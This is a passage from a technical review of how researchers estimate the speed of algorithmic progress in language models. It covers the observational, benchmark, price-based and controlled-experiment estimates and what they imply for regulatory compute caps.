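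Ho and colleagues fitted a whole curve, so they did not have to choose one target level of performance. But the fit assumes that better methods multiply effective parameters and data by the same factors at every level. If that assumption is wrong, their single halving time averages over rates that differ from level to level.

### Selection bias

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a problem that more data of the same kind would not solve. It comes from the assumption, which Ho now rejects, that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Developers can learn how good their methods are from small experiments before they decide how much compute and data to use. The scale of a model may therefore be correlated with the quality of its developer's methods, which researchers cannot observe.

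Whitfill shows the effect in a simplified version of the equation that contains only the data term:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − b × t − β × ε

Here ε measures how much better a developer's methods are than the average for that date. Researchers cannot observe ε, so they fit the equation without it. If developers with better methods also use larger datasets, the fit wrongly attributes some of the benefit of those methods to the data. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, b/β, is too low. If developers with better methods use less data, the estimate of β is too low and the estimated rate is too high, provided the correlation is not too strong.

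A company with skilled engineers may be good at both designing algorithms and collecting data. But a company whose methods already put it ahead of its rivals has less reason to pay for a larger dataset. Economic theory does not establish which effect is stronger, so it is unclear whether the 8-month halving time is too long or too short.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran simulations with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. He set the true rate of progress to 45% a year, a halving time of about 18 months. The estimated rate was 16.5%, a halving time of about 50 months, when the correlation between dataset size and the quality of methods was 0.5. It was 93% when the correlation was −0.5, a halving time of about 9 months, which is close to the published figure. Whitfill warns that the size of the bias depends on how much he assumed developers to differ.

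Whitfill's other evidence comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers change the amount of data but keep the algorithm fixed. These give a β of about 0.37, against 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. If the fitted β is nine times too small, dividing by it makes progress look nine times too fast. An 8-month halving time would then really be six years, and efficiency would improve by about 12% a year instead of 2.8-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

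Selection alone cannot explain the whole gap between them, at least in his simplified equation. A bias that lowers the estimate of β also raises the estimate of b, because datasets grew over time and the fit attributes some of their benefit to the date. If selection had cut β to a ninth of its true value, the estimated rate would be 9g + 8c, where g is the true rate of algorithmic progress and c is the growth rate of datasets. The preprint's estimate for data is 0.9 a year, so even with no algorithmic progress, c could be no more than about 0.11, or 12% growth a year. But Whitfill's simulation results imply that the datasets in the sample grew about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a bias that merely halved β would produce the entire estimate of 0.9 with no true progress, and a stronger bias would mean that algorithms had been getting worse.

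The factor of nine is therefore a poor correction to the 8-month figure. Selection can distort the result badly even when it explains only a small part of the gap in β. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the low exponents and suspected that they came from the range of model sizes in their data, where steep and shallow scaling laws are hard to tell apart.

Whitfill argues that the same problem affects almost any estimate based on models that developers chose to build. Researchers could address it by running experiments in which they set the compute or the algorithm themselves. They could also look for events that changed how much compute developers had without affecting the quality of their algorithms, as an unexpected chip shortage might.

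## Estimates from the benchmark scores and prices of released models

Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023. To study newer models, researchers have used benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) and the prices companies charge for running a model. Their estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3× to 60× a year. Much of this spread arises because the studies measure different things, and only some describe the step from one leading model to the next.

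### One capability scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two. Weak models all score near zero on a hard one, and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and four co-authors from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They modelled each score as

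score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The slope α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted C, D and α to all the scores together, which let them compare two models even if nobody had tested both on the same benchmark.

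The capability scale uses neither release dates nor training compute. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

To separate the effect of algorithms from that of physical compute F, the researchers assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is a model's "algorithmic quality". If b rises by Δb over a year, developers can reach the same capability with less compute. Setting k ln F₁ + b₁ equal to k ln F₂ + b₂ and rearranging gives the algorithmic multiplier for the year:

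F₁/F₂ = e^(Δb/k)

Among non-distilled models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k = 0.168, the multiplier is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 a year. This gives a halving time of 4.7 months, compared with 8 months in the estimate from the published record.

### How three model families determine the result

Compute and algorithms improved together here too, which makes k hard to estimate. The researchers avoided this problem by comparing models of different sizes within a family, for which the developer had used the same methods and data. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The table shows the yearly multiplier calculated with each family's k.

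| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7 to 50) |

The overall range is therefore 1× to 50× a year. Each interval covers only the uncertainty in how fast b rose, with k held fixed. The researchers could not explain the low slope for Llama 3.1 and were more suspicious of that result, but they had no strong reason to exclude it.

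A low k raises the estimate in two ways. It makes the divisor in Δb/k smaller, and it attributes less of the growth in capability to compute, which leaves more for algorithms. Since b is C − k ln F, the exponent can also be written as

Δb/k = ΔC/k − Δ(ln F)

The first term on the right is the growth in effective compute and the second is the growth in physical compute, both as logarithms. If capability rises by 0.55 units in a year, effective compute grows 16-fold with k = 0.20 but 98-fold with k = 0.12. A regulator inferring a step from a rise in benchmark scores would face the same problem. It is also unclear whether slopes from Meta's models apply to other developers' models.

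Other ways of fitting the data gave multipliers from 2.7× to 20×. When the researchers estimated k from all models with known compute, they got 0.22, and the multiplier fell to 2.7× (95% interval 1.1 to 6.5). This probably understates progress, because it attributes to compute some of the gains from better methods. A regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20× (7 to 40), but it cannot separate the two effects well either. Following the models with the highest b, instead of the most capable ones, gave 9×, with estimates from 3 to 40. All these versions assume that k stays the same over time, which rules out scale-dependent gains.

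### Testing for a faster pace

A regulator who relies on a historical rate needs to know when that rate has changed. The researchers tested whether their scale would reveal a doubling in the pace of capability growth. They simulated 30 benchmarks and several hundred models with a known acceleration, and gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They fitted a line with one bend to the leading models and compared the slopes before and after the bend.

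With moderate noise, a doubling would be detectable within two to three months if all models had sped up. Noise affected the delay most. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

But in simulations with no acceleration, the test gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of observation. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the test caught all of them, only about 23% of alarms would be real at the average false alarm rate. The researchers recommend using the test to flag possible accelerations for further study.

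In the real data, the method found a bend in April 2024, when growth in capability rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 falls just short of the researchers' threshold of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had also found signs of a change in 2024. The length of tasks that models could complete had been doubling about every seven months, then began doubling about every four.

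Capability on this scale depends on the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling the pace means squaring the yearly growth factor. In Anthropic's example, 9-fold growth becomes 81-fold. The test cannot show whether the extra growth comes from algorithms or from physical compute.

Progress may have accelerated further since. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The estimate drew partly on Anthropic's own version of this capability scale. METR cautioned that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

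### The falling cost of catching up

Researchers can also choose a level of capability and track the least compute anyone has used to reach it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses this method only as a check and describes it as quite unreliable. The estimates range from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The paper illustrates the problem with GPT-5, which was released about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

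MIRI's Technical Governance Team based its December 2025 estimate on this method. Aaron Scher, who wrote the estimate, combined Epoch AI's figures for training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He set thresholds at every five points on the index. For each threshold, he found the first model to reach it and then every later model that did so with less compute than any before it. The slope of a line through these models gives how much the compute needed to reach the threshold falls each year.

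The rates at different thresholds ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year. Their median was 16×, a halving time of 2.9 months. Scher also calculated a weighted average of the rates' logarithms, which gave 57× a year, a halving time of 2 months. He chose the weights by judgement and gave no weight to the highest thresholds, each of which had at most two record-holders.

The average depends heavily on the 45-point threshold, which produced the rate of 30,000×. That rate comes from six models released within seven months. Without that threshold, and with the other weights unchanged, the average would be about 25×.

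As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about one eleventh of the training compute. This is equivalent to a reduction of about 46× a year. However, the newer model generated about seven times as many tokens on the index's tests and, at Scher's preferred prices, cost about 11 times as much to run on them. This higher running cost offset some of the saving in training.

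After considering other evidence, Scher forecast that catch-up progress over the following year would be about 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

### Objections to the catch-up estimate

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, questioned the estimate in an online discussion. He argued that it depended too much on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could easily match these models with less. Scher removed both models and found that the weighted average fell only to 44×, while the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, though he considered the fall in the average significant for the removal of two models. He still thought the method was unreliable, because its results varied widely and were sensitive to choices that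 should not matter much.

Missing data may have a similar effect. Some leading proprietary models, such as OpenAI's o1, are absent because nobody has a good estimate of their training compute. If o1 reached a threshold before Grok 3 and used less compute, the line should start lower and fall less steeply.

Shah also suspected that newer models looked more efficient because developers had trained them towards the benchmarks, or because test questions had leaked into their training data. Scher agreed that these were important limitations. The Rosetta Stone paper had looked for signs of training towards benchmarks by comparing benchmarks on which leading companies report results with those on which they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on its scale for the benchmarks that companies report, which is about two and a half months of progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically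 significant. This suggests that training towards benchmarks explains little of the overall trend, though the effect could be larger for the small models that often set records for efficiency.

They disagreed more about reasoning models, which can do better by using more compute on each answer. Shah argued that training compute is therefore no longer a good measure of what a capability costs. Scher replied that running costs are usually small compared with the budget of someone planning serious harm, and cited a study in which AI-written software exploits cost about $24 each. This is a reasonable argument about the spread of dangerous capabilities, which is Scher's concern, but it does not show how much training methods have improved.

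One reader pointed out that if developers make cheap models mainly by distilling expensive ones, someone still has to train the expensive model first. Scher saw no reason to exclude distilled models from a measure of catch-up progress, since developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. Including them is right for estimating how quickly a capability will spread, but it makes the figure a poor guide to how quickly the leading developer can move beyond its own best model.

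Shah eventually agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up progress. He and Scher both predicted how much compute the most efficient model with an index score of 65 would need by 29 September 2026. A year before that date, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached that score with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold reduction, with an 80% interval of about 4-fold to 63-fold. He added that this reduction would probably overstate what he considered catch-up progress.

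### What prices show

If better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run a model, its price should fall. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked the cost of running models on benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price per token at the time, which accounts for models with cheap tokens but long answers. Their main analysis includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

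The price of a given score fell by about 5 to 10 times a year. Part of this fall came from lower profit margins, so the researchers looked separately at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can offer these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Among these models, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell 4.6-fold a year.

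Hardware prices for the same performance also fell, by about 30% a year. Dividing 4.6 by 1/0.7, or 1.43, leaves 3.2× a year for algorithms, with a 90% interval from 1.5× to 6.8×. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the same calculation gave 3.3× (1.4 to 7.9).

This result depends on which models the researchers include. With all open-weight models, the figure for GPQA Diamond was 0.85×, which would mean that running costs had risen slightly after adjusting for hardware. The interval, from 0.43× to 1.7×, is consistent with no progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers optimise for goals other than a low cost on these benchmarks. The trend also varied with performance. Before adjusting for hardware, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

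The figure of 3× closely matches the 8-month halving time, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes. The match only weakly confirms the estimate, because prices reflect the compute used to run a model, whereas effective compute concerns training. A developer can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, by training a small model on more data than is efficient for training alone.

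Running costs can also distort the estimates based on capability. The cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because developers built larger models that reasoned for longer. Controlling for this cost cut the measured rate of progress on GPQA Diamond by about half. The Rosetta Stone scale includes capability gained from higher running costs, but F includes only training compute. Some of the apparent rise in algorithmic quality may therefore come from spending more on each answer.

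In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without more compute. To estimate the rate of algorithmic progress, he pooled the price-based estimate for GPQA Diamond with three estimates based on training, which gave about 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. Uncertainty about this rate accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the simulations' answer, more than all the other inputs combined.

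### Frontier and catch-up progress

Frontier progress is harder to measure than catch-up progress. A researcher would need to know how much compute last year's methods would have required to match this year's best model, and nobody has trained a model that good with those methods.

Catch-up can be faster because latecomers know that the goal is achievable and can borrow methods or distil from stronger models. Epoch AI cites the language model DistilBERT, which was distilled from BERT and kept 97% of its capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, but did not surpass it. The measurement method adds to the difference because it starts with the first model to reach a level, however inefficient, and then selects the most efficient later models from any developer. If some models' compute is underestimated by chance, those models are especially likely to be selected.

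Frontier progress could still be the faster of the two if returns to compute diminish quickly, as the hardest accuracy targets for image classifiers suggest. Scher was unsure how strongly returns diminish on practical tasks.

In a single dataset, Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over their sample period, far more than the 7.5-fold gain shared by all developers. The larger figure also includes the effects of developers' private techniques and of features of particular models. They attributed most of the improvement at the frontier to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute.

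Studies that hold compute fixed also suggest slower progress. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the highest scores that models typically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. Limits fitted to earlier models stayed accurate to within 2% for later ones on four of six benchmarks, but the limit for mathematics kept rising. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the same training compute. The improvement was equivalent to a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

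The table lists the main estimates, with halving times calculated from the yearly rates.

| Source | What it measures | Rate per year | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Frontier progress | 6× | 1× to 50× | 4.7 months |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up progress | 16× | 2× to 30,000× across thresholds | 2.9 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up progress | 57× | same thresholds | 2 months |
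| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a model | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× | 7.1 months |
| Tadepalli | Mostly running costs, pooled with training | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× | 9 months |

Epoch AI has not narrowed the range since. Its February 2026 review found that the error bars on published estimates for pre-training ran from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page lists work published between then and mid-September 2026 on new models' scores and the automation of research. None of that work gives a newer estimate of the yearly rate.

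Frontier progress is the relevant kind for a cap on new frontier models, because the leading developer has no stronger model to copy. Catch-up progress matters more for fixed compute thresholds. Regulators could keep lowering the thresholds, but according to *The Closing Window*, developers could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors.

Catch-up progress would also affect a cap that applies to every developer. At 16× a year, a company behind the frontier could become 4 times as efficient in six months, and at 60× a year, almost 8 times as efficient. That gain would use up or exceed a cap of 4 without any increase in physical compute, even if the company's new model were no more capable than one a competitor had already released. A regulator concerned only with new capabilities could exempt such models.

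For the leading developer, a rate of 6× a year gives a multiplier of 2.4 over six months, so under a cap of 4 its physical compute could grow 1.6-fold. The range runs from 1× a year, at which the developer could quadruple its physical compute, to 50× a year, at which it would have to cut its physical compute by more than 40%.

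## Controlled training experiments

In the records behind these estimates, better methods and larger training runs arrived together, but researchers can separate their effects by training models themselves. They train one model with an innovation and one without it, keep everything else the same and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. This avoids the selection bias that Whitfill described, because the experimenters decide how much compute each method gets. But few groups could afford such a comparison at the scale of a leading model, so the published experiments are small. How useful they are for setting a cap depends on whether gains in small models carry over to large ones.

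### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach and colleagues built a small modern transformer and removed its improvements one at a time, a method called ablation. They trained the models on a standard collection of web text and tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters.

Most of the individual gains were small. Transformers contain normalization steps, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Placing these before each block of the network instead of after it cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. AdamW, the standard optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters), was 1.67 times as efficient as plain gradient descent. Three schedules for lowering the learning rate during training differed by less than 5%.

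The gains also overlapped. The researchers' older baseline was an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one token at a time and was common in language modelling before the transformer. Together, all the innovations they tested, including the transformer, gave a multiplier of 7.9 over the LSTM, while the product of the individual gains was 21.7. Perhaps some innovations solve the same problem, so the second adds little once the first is in place.

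A developer that measured each of its improvements separately and multiplied the results could therefore overstate its step by a factor of almost 3, making a true step of 3 look like a step of 8. Under a cap, this error would make the developer scale up less than the rule allows. Comparing the complete old method with the complete new one avoids the problem.

### Gains that grow with compute

A multiplier of 7.9 is tiny compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' fit implies. Gundlach and colleagues' explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss that each type reached for a given amount of compute C:

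L = E + A × C^(−α)

They set the irreducible loss E to 1.9 for both. The exponent α, which determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer:

C_LSTM = K × C_transformer^(0.093/0.067) = K × C_transformer^1.39

Here K is a constant. If a developer increases a transformer's compute 10-fold, an LSTM's compute must increase about 24-fold to match the transformer's loss, so the transformer's multiplier rises by a factor of 2.4. Even within the range of the experiments, the fitted curves show the LSTM needing about 7 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and about 25 times as much to reach 4.4.

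Later improvements to the transformer had little effect on the exponent. A version using 2017 methods had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. Transformers trained with plain gradient descent also scaled much like those trained with AdamW.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other large gain that depends on scale, from a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on more parameters, and in 2022 the Chinchilla law showed that developers should increase parameters and data about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain rather than measuring it, by assuming that the Chinchilla law was correct and working out how much compute the earlier recommendation would waste. The gain was a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a frontier training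 run in 2023.

They then extended their curves to that scale and multiplied three factors:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (other innovations) ≈ 3,360

The last factor covers innovations whose gains are assumed to be constant. The total averages 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023, which is a halving time of 11 months.

The reconstructed total is smaller than the 22,000-fold gain by a factor of 6.5, but the two cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues treat both as running from 2012 to 2023, whereas Ho and colleagues gave the 22,000-fold figure for 2014 to 2023. An 8-month halving time over the full 11 years would give a gain of about 93,000-fold, which is 28 times the reconstructed total. The reconstruction leaves out better data and tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), which could account for part of the difference.

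Ho and colleagues concluded from published results that changes in scaling exponents contributed little to progress. Gundlach and colleagues disagree, and they have better evidence on this point because their experiments varied method and scale separately, although with much smaller models.

### How much the extrapolation can support

The transformers in the scaling experiments had at most about 29 million parameters, and the largest took roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The reconstruction extends the fitted curves by about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in an exponent produces a large error in the total.

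Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the two exponents 25% narrower or wider. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and pivoted the curve around that point, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed only the exponent, which pivots the curve at 1 FLOP, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The second range is too wide, because its extreme curves no longer pass near the measured losses.

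Whether 25% is a reasonable error is a matter of judgement. The statistical intervals on the exponents are at most ±0.001, or about 4% of the gap. But those intervals assume that Gundlach and colleagues trained each network as well as possible, and they expect imperfect tuning to matter more. They found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. If similar improvements to LSTMs remain undiscovered, the true gap is narrower. The total has also changed considerably between versions of the paper, and an earlier version put it at 6,930×.

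The range is much narrower when expressed as a yearly rate. Over 11 years, a total gain of 485× averages 1.75× a year, and 35,860× averages 2.6× a year. For two models released six months apart, these rates give multipliers of 1.3 and 1.6. A 74-fold uncertainty in the historical total therefore becomes an uncertainty of only about 1.2-fold in the average six-month gain.

Some single steps are still much larger than the average suggests. At the scale of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers equals nearly eight years of progress at 2.1× a year, whereas Ho and colleagues' estimate implied about two years.

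Small trials may also fail to reveal such a step in advance. An innovation like the transformer can show a modest gain in a small experiment but a gain equivalent to hundreds of times more compute in the final run. A developer that relied on the small trial would underestimate the size of its step and could exceed a cap without knowing it.

### The same models, measured against two references

Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which run only part of the network for each token. The models all use the same methods, but each is trained with more compute than the last. The algorithmic multiplier grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against dense transformers, which run the whole network for every token.

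Both figures are correct. The developer in this example invents nothing after the first model. Its advantage over the LSTM grows every year only because its training runs get larger, and transformers benefit more from scale than LSTMs do. Its advantage over the dense transformer stays constant because the researchers assume that a mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale.

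That assumption may be wrong. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), Tillman cites two other studies that put the gain at 7× for 10²² FLOP and 20× for 10²⁰, and both found that it grows with compute. If so, the multiplier over dense transformers would also grow, though at a different rate from the multiplier over LSTMs.

More experiments could make each rate more precise, just as better data could in principle narrow the error bars on the 8-month halving time. But the two rates would still differ, because the measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on which older method is used for comparison.

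The choice of reference architecture can decide whether a model is legal. If a developer keeps its methods unchanged and trains a new transformer with four times the physical compute of its last one, the step is 4 when measured against a dense transformer with the same scaling exponent, but 4^1.39, or 6.9, when measured against an LSTM. A cap of 5 would permit the model under the first reference and forbid it under the second. A cap of 4 would let the developer quadruple its physical compute under the first reference but increase it only 2.7-fold under the second.

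If a rule names no reference, developers can choose the one that gives the smallest step. Even honest developers could choose different references, and a regulator could not then compare their reports. OpenAI's 2023 policy of testing after a twofold increase in effective compute had this weakness.

Older references also require more extrapolation. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, nobody can check how much compute an LSTM would have needed. Under the formula for the Chinchilla gain, the multiplier rises from 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to about 130 at 10²⁶, so a developer measured against the 2020 recommendation would get credit for more algorithmic progress simply by scaling up. A reference close to the developer's previous method avoids most of these problems.

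### Re-tests of faster optimizers

A multiplier also depends on how well researchers tune the older method. New optimizers are a good test of this, because their inventors usually report a speed-up over Adam or its variant AdamW, and other researchers can repeat the comparison.

The inventors of an optimizer called LAMB claimed that it outperformed Adam at training the language model BERT on very large batches of text. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021), another team tuned Adam more carefully and got better results than those published for LAMB in the same number of training steps.

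In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, several with claimed speed-ups of 1.4× to 2×. They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the data that the Chinchilla law recommends. For models with up to about 0.5 billion parameters, they tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time until no further change helped.

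Many earlier studies had used a weak baseline, AdamW with settings from the GPT-3 paper. Changing only the learning rate made a model with 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast. No alternative optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup from the best ones fell to about 1.1× for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

Even 1.1× may overstate the saving in compute, because Wen and colleagues mainly counted how many tokens each optimizer needed to reach a given loss. The fastest optimizers also do more arithmetic per step. Good implementations keep this overhead below 10%, but an overhead close to 10% would cancel much of the gain.

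The decline with scale is the opposite of what happened with the transformer. Small experiments can therefore produce estimates that are too high or too low, so a regulator cannot correct for scale by always adjusting the results in the same direction.

Re-tests sometimes disagree. In another benchmark, Semenov and colleagues found that AdEMAMix and Mars, two refinements of AdamW, beat an optimizer called Muon. Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat Mars, though they did not test AdEMAMix. They attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most careful tuning with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. The ranking also depends on when researchers compare the optimizers, because the loss curves can cross as the learning rate falls near the end of training.

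For a scientific comparison, the old method should be as well tuned as the new one, but a cap should compare the new model with the previous model as it was actually trained. If a developer trained its previous model with poor settings, fixing them makes the next model better for the same compute, and that improvement is part of the step between the two. Comparing the new model with a retuned version of the old method would hide it. With a twofold tuning error like the one Wen and colleagues found in the GPT-3 settings, a step of 6 would be measured as a step of 3.

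### Gains from better data

Loss is a poor measure of improvements in training data, because models trained on data that resembles the test text tend to get a lower loss. Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) used benchmark scores instead. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one publicly available model recipe and one public collection of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the text ranged from pages linked on Reddit to much larger web collections filtered by trained classifiers. They trained models from scratch on different combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

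At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a multiplier of 12.0 over 2019 data, while the newest recipe gave 3.7 over the 2019 recipe. This supports Ho's suspicion that better data accounts for most of the progress. Patel and Han also found that the sum of a fixed effect for the data and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores, and they describe the two gains as mostly independent.

Their compute multipliers for data and recipe overlap more than this description implies. Multiplying the two, 12.0 and 3.7, gives 44, but when they changed data and recipe together, the gain was only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. That is about a third of the product, a shortfall similar to the one in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. A developer that asked its data team and its architecture team for separate multipliers would face the same overlap.

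The interval on the joint rate is narrow, from 1.49× to 1.65×, but it spans only one standard deviation on each side and leaves out much of the uncertainty from tuning. Patel and Han tuned mainly the learning rate. Their results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than those trained on the older Reddit-based text, probably because little of that material helps with everyday questions in English, and a programming test might reverse the result.

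Patel and Han expect the balance between data and recipes to change in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from strict filtering, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Tillman cites, found that the benefit of filtering shrinks with compute and that with enough compute it is best not to filter. Many changes to model recipes instead become more useful with scale. They prevent failures that occur only in long training runs or very large models, so they save almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

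### Progress without the transformer

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, sorts progress into categories using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes 2× or 3× of this to mixtures of experts and less than 1.5× to five smaller innovations that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and allows another 2× for techniques they omitted. He could not estimate the gain from methods that let models handle longer texts. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models and wrote the analysis quickly, so the figures are informed guesses.

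He checked them against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests one way to divide the 600-fold saving:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (more efficient use of chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

Only the gains in algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance. Together they come to 40×, or about 1.7× a year, close to Patel and Han's 1.57×. The agreement is encouraging, but Byrnes chose the factors to fit a known total.

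Byrnes also warns against counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and its utilization (the share of the chips' theoretical speed that it achieves) falls from 60% to 40%. If its engineers restore utilization to 60%, they might report a 1.5× algorithmic improvement. But the count of physical compute already includes the extra operations, so counting the improvement in the algorithmic multiplier too would inflate the step by a factor of 1.5.

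He suspects that such double counting explains part of Dario Amodei's higher estimate. Amodei guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4× a year, which would produce a 16,000-fold gain over seven years. He wrote that leading companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because their experiments include only published methods.

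Tillman asks how quickly algorithms would have improved if compute had stayed constant. In the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, the gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400× when compute follows its historical growth, but only 155× at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. These gains correspond to halving times of about 7 and 13 months. Most of the 155× comes from the switch to transformers, so the rate since then would be much slower.

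The table compares these estimates. The yearly rates and halving times follow from the totals and periods.

| Source | Period | Total gain | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2014–2023 | 22,000× | 3.0× | 7.5 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, growing compute | 2012–2023 | 3,360× | 2.1× | 11 months |
| Tillman, constant compute | 2017–2025 | 155× | 1.9× | 13 months |
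| Byrnes, GPT-2 to nanochat | 2019–2026 | 40× | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 15× | 1.6× | 18 months |

The last two estimates start after the transformer was introduced, which partly explains why they are lower. They may describe an ordinary generation better than the longer averages do, but only for small models built with public methods. None of these experiments covers reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the past two years. Tillman suspects that reinforcement learning works better at larger scales, but nobody has measured how its multiplier changes with compute.

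Tillman argues that if most gains depend on scale, a fixed ceiling on training runs would hold back capabilities more than the 8-month halving time suggests. Proposals that let compute grow while trying to restrain algorithms would work less well. Larger training runs make good methods easier to notice, since even a clumsy version of the transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. They may also reveal methods that have no advantage in smaller runs, and past rates of progress offer little guidance about how much those methods would add. A cap on growth between generations slows the growth of compute without stopping it, so developers would still reach such methods, but later.

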